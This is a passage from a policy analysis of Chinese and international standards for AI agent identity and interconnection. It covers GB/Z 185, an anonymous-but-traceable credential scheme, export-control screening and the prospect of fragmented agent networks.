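O'Melveny, Morgan Lewis and Zhou all conclude that moving a company's headquarters no longer reliably puts it beyond Beijing's reach. Morgan Lewis calls the principle "origin over domicile", meaning that officials consider where engineers developed the technology and gained their expertise as well as where the company is now. American chip rules also go beyond a subsidiary's address, but they depend on where its parent company is headquartered. Manus's engineers wrote its first version in Beijing, which the company can't change in the way that a parent can move or sell a subsidiary.

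The United States has also intervened in the ownership of a company registered abroad. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese-founded parent, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but American law forced it to give up control of TikTok's US business. Chambers notes that Congress explained its reasons and that ByteDance could challenge the law up to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 2025. Meta and Manus received no explanation and had no right of appeal.

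Beijing's power over a company that has left China depends on the ties that the company, its founders and its buyer still have there. Morgan Lewis lists among these ties the founders' families, Chinese employees and customers, and the buyer's own business in China. A startup whose founders had no family in China and whose buyer sold nothing there could more easily ignore an order, so Meta's compliance doesn't show that every buyer would comply.

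The technology's tie to China would also be weaker if founders left before they built anything. If Chinese engineers wrote the first version of an agent in Singapore, the NDRC would have little basis for a claim. Manus moved only after its product had become famous, when Beijing had a reason to object and evidence that the work had begun in China.

Companies that start in China now face conflicting American and Chinese rules. American investors want proof that a company has left China, but Beijing may treat the steps it takes to leave as an attempt to evade Chinese control. Morgan Lewis adds that when Beijing asserts authority over a relocated company, American regulators have more reason to regard it as Chinese. Moving to Singapore can still give such a company foreign customers and a base outside China, as it has for Manus, but it no longer reliably allows a sale to an American buyer.

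## Identity checks when agents connect

The American chip rules and China's order on Manus both depend on who is behind a company. MCP and A2A messages don't carry that information. A government that can't stop agent software at the border could encourage or require services to refuse any agent that doesn't prove who is responsible for it. Model providers already check some customers when they open an account, but this check would apply each time an agent connects. China is building a national system of this kind, though its stated aims are different from export control. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the new rules are meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents.

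### China's Agent Interconnection Protocol

On June 26, 2026, China's standards agency presented GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on how agents connect. The series introduces a domestic protocol called the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP), according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a notice from SESEC, a European standards office in China. Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* reports that a state standards institute led the drafting and that Huawei and Tsinghua University took part. Its headline counts eight documents, but official descriptions list seven.

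Most of the seven parts have a rough counterpart in the protocols that Chinese companies already use:

| Part of GB/Z 185 | Subject | Nearest existing counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall architecture | None |
| 2 | Identity codes | Identifiers in the Agent Network Protocol |
| 3 | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | Logins that MCP and A2A leave to other systems |
| 4 | Descriptions of what an agent can do | A2A's Agent Card |
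| 5 | Discovery | Directories in the Agent Network Protocol |
| 6 | Interaction between agents | A2A tasks |
| 7 | Tool use | MCP tool calls |

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how the parts fit together:

1. **Registration.** A registration provider verifies the agent, opens an account for it, and issues credentials and an identity code that belongs to that agent alone. The provider can later suspend or revoke them.
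2. **Discovery.** The agent publishes a description of its abilities. A separate service matches requests with suitable agents and can route messages between them.
3. **Authentication and authorization.** Before two agents interact, each checks the other's identity. The credentials and the result of the check determine what each agent may do.
4. **Tool use.** The agent calls outside tools in a standard format, and the permission checks apply here too.

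If the freight-price server in Singapore adopted these rules, the Shenzhen firm's agent would have to prove its identity before it could request a price. The ministry's explanation doesn't specify whether the server would also receive the name of the agent's owner.

The series is only guidance for now, so companies can ignore it. SESEC reports that the standards agency plans to make the identity code rules mandatory after trials, and warns that every agent operating in China may then need a code. The first group of trials began in December 2025 and, according to Ma, includes 27 organizations.

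China is also preparing a mandatory standard on the security of agent applications. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), dated June 27, gives the drafters 18 months, so the text would be finished around the end of 2027. The notice doesn't specify whether the standard will require identity codes.

A mandatory code would let Beijing keep foreign agents out of Chinese services. It would do little to help Washington keep Chinese agents out of American services, because services outside China would not have to ask for the code.

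### Whether AIP can work with MCP and A2A

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology argues that there is no international consensus on MCP and A2A and that they don't fully meet the industry's needs. AIP has many of the same functions, so an agent built only for AIP would probably need an adapter to exchange tasks with an A2A agent. AIP also requires both agents to authenticate each other first. An ordinary A2A agent doesn't have the Chinese identity code needed for this, and an adapter that translates messages couldn't supply one.

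Some Chinese engineers want to add identity checks to the existing protocols instead. In *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose "agent gateways" that register agents, assign identity codes and help agents find one another. Agents would then communicate directly over A2A and reach their tools through MCP. Each gateway could also keep a list of other domains it trusts, which would limit the outside agents its own agents can find and work with.

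Li and colleagues submitted this proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a later draft from Huawei and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It divides the system into domains whose names closely match those in GB/Z 185, so China may be trying to bring its national design into international standards. SESEC expects similar proposals at other standards bodies. Neither draft is a finished standard, and IETF drafts expire after six months.

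Large companies may simply support several protocols. Huawei helped write GB/Z 185 and already uses A2A to connect its assistant to other companies' apps.

### A credential that hides the owner's name

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, July 2026) describes China's second, more unusual design, a national identity system that lets the authorities trace an agent to its owner but hides the owner from every business the agent deals with. The paper's authors include staff of China's internet registry, CNNIC, and of the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the planning agency that ordered the Manus sale undone. The first author runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The authors know the system well but have an interest in its success.

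It works in four steps:

1. **Registration.** The owner opens SIC's app, which sends them to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service checks the person's face and identity, then gives SIC a reference number and a confirmation that the person is real, but no name. SIC issues the person a digital identifier. If the owner is a company, a service that manages China's business registration data does the checking instead.
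2. **Linking the agent.** The owner installs a connector supplied by SIC. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one with SIC. SIC returns a signed credential that links the agent's key to the owner's identifier. CNNIC also gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.
3. **Proof for each call.** When the agent calls a service that requires identification, it uses the credential to generate a new proof. The service learns that the agent has a verified owner, but not who the owner is, and keeps the proof as a record. If SIC has revoked the credential, the next call that requires a proof will fail.
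4. **Tracing.** If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent. It then orders the Ministry of Public Security to match the number to a name.

The connector is an MCP server, so this part of China's identity system uses a protocol that Anthropic designed. This suggests that identity checks are technically compatible with MCP, even if GB/Z 185 takes a different approach.

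Splitting the records between the two agencies protects owners against leaks, because a thief would need both SIC's records of agents and the ministry's records of names to link an agent to its owner. But both agencies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues concede that no technical barrier stops a government that can compel both from making that link. Each agency can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check a complete trace, and the agencies don't tell owners when a trace has identified them.

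A stronger design would use cryptography to split the power to trace among several parties, so that an improper trace would be impossible unless enough of them cooperated. He and his colleagues accept that this would resist abuse better, but they used the two-agency split because the ministry's identity service already worked that way and their project had no authority to change it.

### Trials and missing results

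The paper contains no deployment data. The authors wrote it before the system's public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, and promised to report later on misuse and on how often the authorities traced an agent. They warned that a count of zero could mean that the system deters misuse, that it is too new, or that hardly anyone uses it. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of the launch or any results.

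More is known about two other Chinese efforts. In July, organizers of an event promoting GB/Z 185 issued identity codes to more than 2,000 agents in key industries, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, is testing its own agent identity network. It began a trial in Xiamen on September 18, after an earlier one in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). By October, CAICT was inviting companies, universities and developers to apply for access (Securities Times, 2026).

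These figures show that Chinese organizations are registering agents, but not how many calls the checks cover, how many agents a service has turned away, or whether anyone has traced a harmful agent to its owner. It is also unclear how the two efforts fit with the system He and colleagues describe.

### What an American provider could learn

No American model provider is known to accept these credentials, so what one could learn from them has to be inferred from the published design. If the provider in Virginia had SIC's public key and trusted it, the provider could use the proof presented by the Shenzhen firm's agent to confirm that the agent belonged to the Chinese system and had a verified owner. A provider that refused all customers in China could reject the agent on that basis.

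The system withholds the owner's name, so the provider couldn't tell whether the owner was a freight company or Huawei, or check it against the Entity List. The provider also couldn't order the two Chinese agencies to identify the owner. The system is built to find someone after an agent has caused harm, but exporters have to screen customers before supplying them.

A credential based on China's business register probably wouldn't reveal a Chinese parent company. American chip rules depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the register mainly shows where a company itself is registered. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba could use a Singapore credential, if one existed, or none at all, while a Shanghai subsidiary of an American company would look Chinese.

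The design lets an agent disclose selected facts about itself, so an issuer could in principle add the country of the ultimate parent company. Someone would have to verify ownership across several countries and keep that information up to date. Companies that would be refused if they answered honestly would have little reason to cooperate. The United States would also rely on Chinese agencies to certify facts it used against Chinese companies.

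Delegation would still hide the Shenzhen firm, because the Singapore logistics company's agent would present its own credential to the provider. The provider could identify the client only if each agent in the chain passed on proof of whom it was working for, and an intermediary could omit that proof to hide its client.

### American, European and internet-standards work

Other identity systems differ mainly in who sees the owner's name. He and colleagues compare their system with three alternatives:

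| System | Who verifies the owner | Who can see the owner's identity | Tracing without the owner's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national system | Government agencies | No business | Yes, by legal orders to two agencies |
| Commercial identity services, such as Okta and Ping Identity | The service itself | The company operating the service | Yes, from the service's records |
| Public "Know Your Agent" schemes | Usually a private company | Anyone dealing with the agent | Often unnecessary |
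| European digital identity wallet | Governments and other approved issuers | Whoever the user chooses to show | No built-in method |

Of these, the commercial and public schemes would be the most useful for export screening, because they connect an agent to a named person or company that a provider could look up. But a provider would need more than a name to check ownership, and the name's reliability depends on how well the vendor checked it. He and colleagues also base their account of the commercial services on marketing material.

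The European wallet lets people and businesses prove selected facts about themselves, such as their age, without showing the rest of their identity documents. It wasn't designed for agents. An owner can choose to disclose nothing, and couldn't practically approve every disclosure for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. Critics also point out a privacy flaw. European law forbids issuers from tracking users without permission, but the current technical formats repeat the same signature each time someone presents a credential, so an issuer that saw the signature could recognize it. These critics have a reason to stress the wallet's weaknesses because they propose a rival model, although they are frank about the weaknesses of their own.

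Internet standards supply common parts of an identity system, but not a complete one. The Chinese national system uses the W3C's standard format for signed credentials. *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao et al., 2025), a proposal by the Agent Network Protocol community, Huawei and China's three big telecom operators, uses the same format. Other researchers have proposed extending OAuth, the login standard that MCP uses, so that an agent can prove who delegated a task to it. An IETF draft called the Agent Name Service describes a directory of agents modeled on the internet's domain name system.

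A shared format lets systems in another country read a credential, but it doesn't make anyone there accept it. The operator of a server in Singapore might be able to verify a Chinese signature and still have no reason to believe the claims in the credential.

### Whether agent networks will split

He and colleagues predict that the "agent economy" will fragment along legal lines. They imagine one country whose courts effectively limit the power to trace agents and another whose courts don't. They argue that the first country should not honor the second's tracing requests unless the second provides equivalent legal protections. Agents from the two countries would then have no shared way to establish responsibility, and the network would split between them.

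The argument is plausible for transactions in which someone may need to sue. If a Chinese agent signed a contract and broke it, a foreign company might need Chinese authorities to find the agent's owner. No countries have yet agreed to recognize each other's agent identities. A bank or insurer could reasonably refuse to deal with such an agent, or insist on dealing with a named company instead.

However, the prediction moves too quickly from what governments should do to what companies will do. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, in which systems can exchange data, from regulatory interoperability, in which countries' rules are consistent. The first can exist without the second. The Singapore server can sell freight prices to an agent in Shenzhen if it is paid in advance, even if the two countries wouldn't help each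 other trace a fraudster. Companies can also manage the risk with contracts, deposits and local subsidiaries.

A split might also follow political alliances more than the quality of courts. Yicai reports that China has published an English version of GB/Z 185, plans Russian and Arabic ones, and wants to promote the standards in Southeast Asia. The first commercial use of CAICT's Xiamen center is tracing goods traded with the BRICS countries, which include China, Russia, India and Brazil. Some of these countries could accept Chinese credentials for the sake of trade, whatever they think of Chinese courts.

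He and colleagues propose to test their prediction by watching which countries sign recognition agreements. That would show whether governments trust each other's identity systems, but not whether agents have stopped working across borders. A better test would compare how often services refuse foreign agents before and after they introduce identity checks, but nobody has published those figures.

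Early technical proposals allow agent networks to remain separate. Zhou and colleagues cover only agents registered in the same operator's network and exclude communication between networks. Li and colleagues make discovery across domains optional and limit it to trusted domains. The engineers may simply have started with the easier problem, but a government could later use the lists of trusted domains to keep foreign agents out.

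If identity checks split into two systems, agents could still exchange work across them through intermediaries. A logistics company with credentials in both systems could accept tasks from one side and pass them to the other, much as the Singapore company does in the delegation example. Such intermediaries would become more valuable as the two systems diverged.

### False identities, privacy and services without checks

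An identity check can correctly identify the person who took it without identifying the person who controls the agent. He and colleagues expect a black market in which people lend or sell their verified identities, as has happened under other real-name systems. Resellers of American models already recruit people to pass identity checks. In the Chinese design, a person needs to pass the facial check only once and can then link any number of agents, so a whole fleet could run under one recruit's identity. Tracing an agent would lead investigators to the recruit, and they would still have to find whoever was paying.

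The system also can't tell agents apart when one agent starts others that share its connector, because they all use the same key. A service can trace a harmful call to the group but not to the agent that made it.

Checks on every call create a large record of what agents do. If the freight agent made 10,000 calls a day and all of them required proof, the services it used would collect more than 3.6 million records a year under one permanent address. Those services could combine their records to build a profile of the agent. They wouldn't have the owner's name, but the agent's activity may reveal it if the agent books one family's appointments or buys one company's supplies. SIC can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed owner.

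When an authorized government body asks, SIC can disable all of an owner's agents at once by revoking their credentials, without knowing who the owner is. He and colleagues say no one has yet decided which bodies may ask or how an owner could appeal. People who fail the facial check can't register agents.

With identity checks, businesses would lose some of the convenience that made MCP and A2A popular. A small toolmaker can now serve agents from anywhere with one piece of software. If China, Europe and the United States each required their own credentials, the toolmaker would have to support all three or give up some customers. Large companies could afford this more easily, and determined evaders with enough money could buy false identities.

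An owner can also avoid the checks by using services that don't require them. Registration in the Chinese system is voluntary under current law. If it ran an open-weight model, the Shenzhen firm could get its freight prices from any tool company that asked only for payment. Identity checks would matter more if the firm needed something that only a few companies supplied, such as a leading hosted model or a large number of rented chips. A company that sells freight prices has many competitors, and it would lose a paying customer each time it turned away an anonymous agent.
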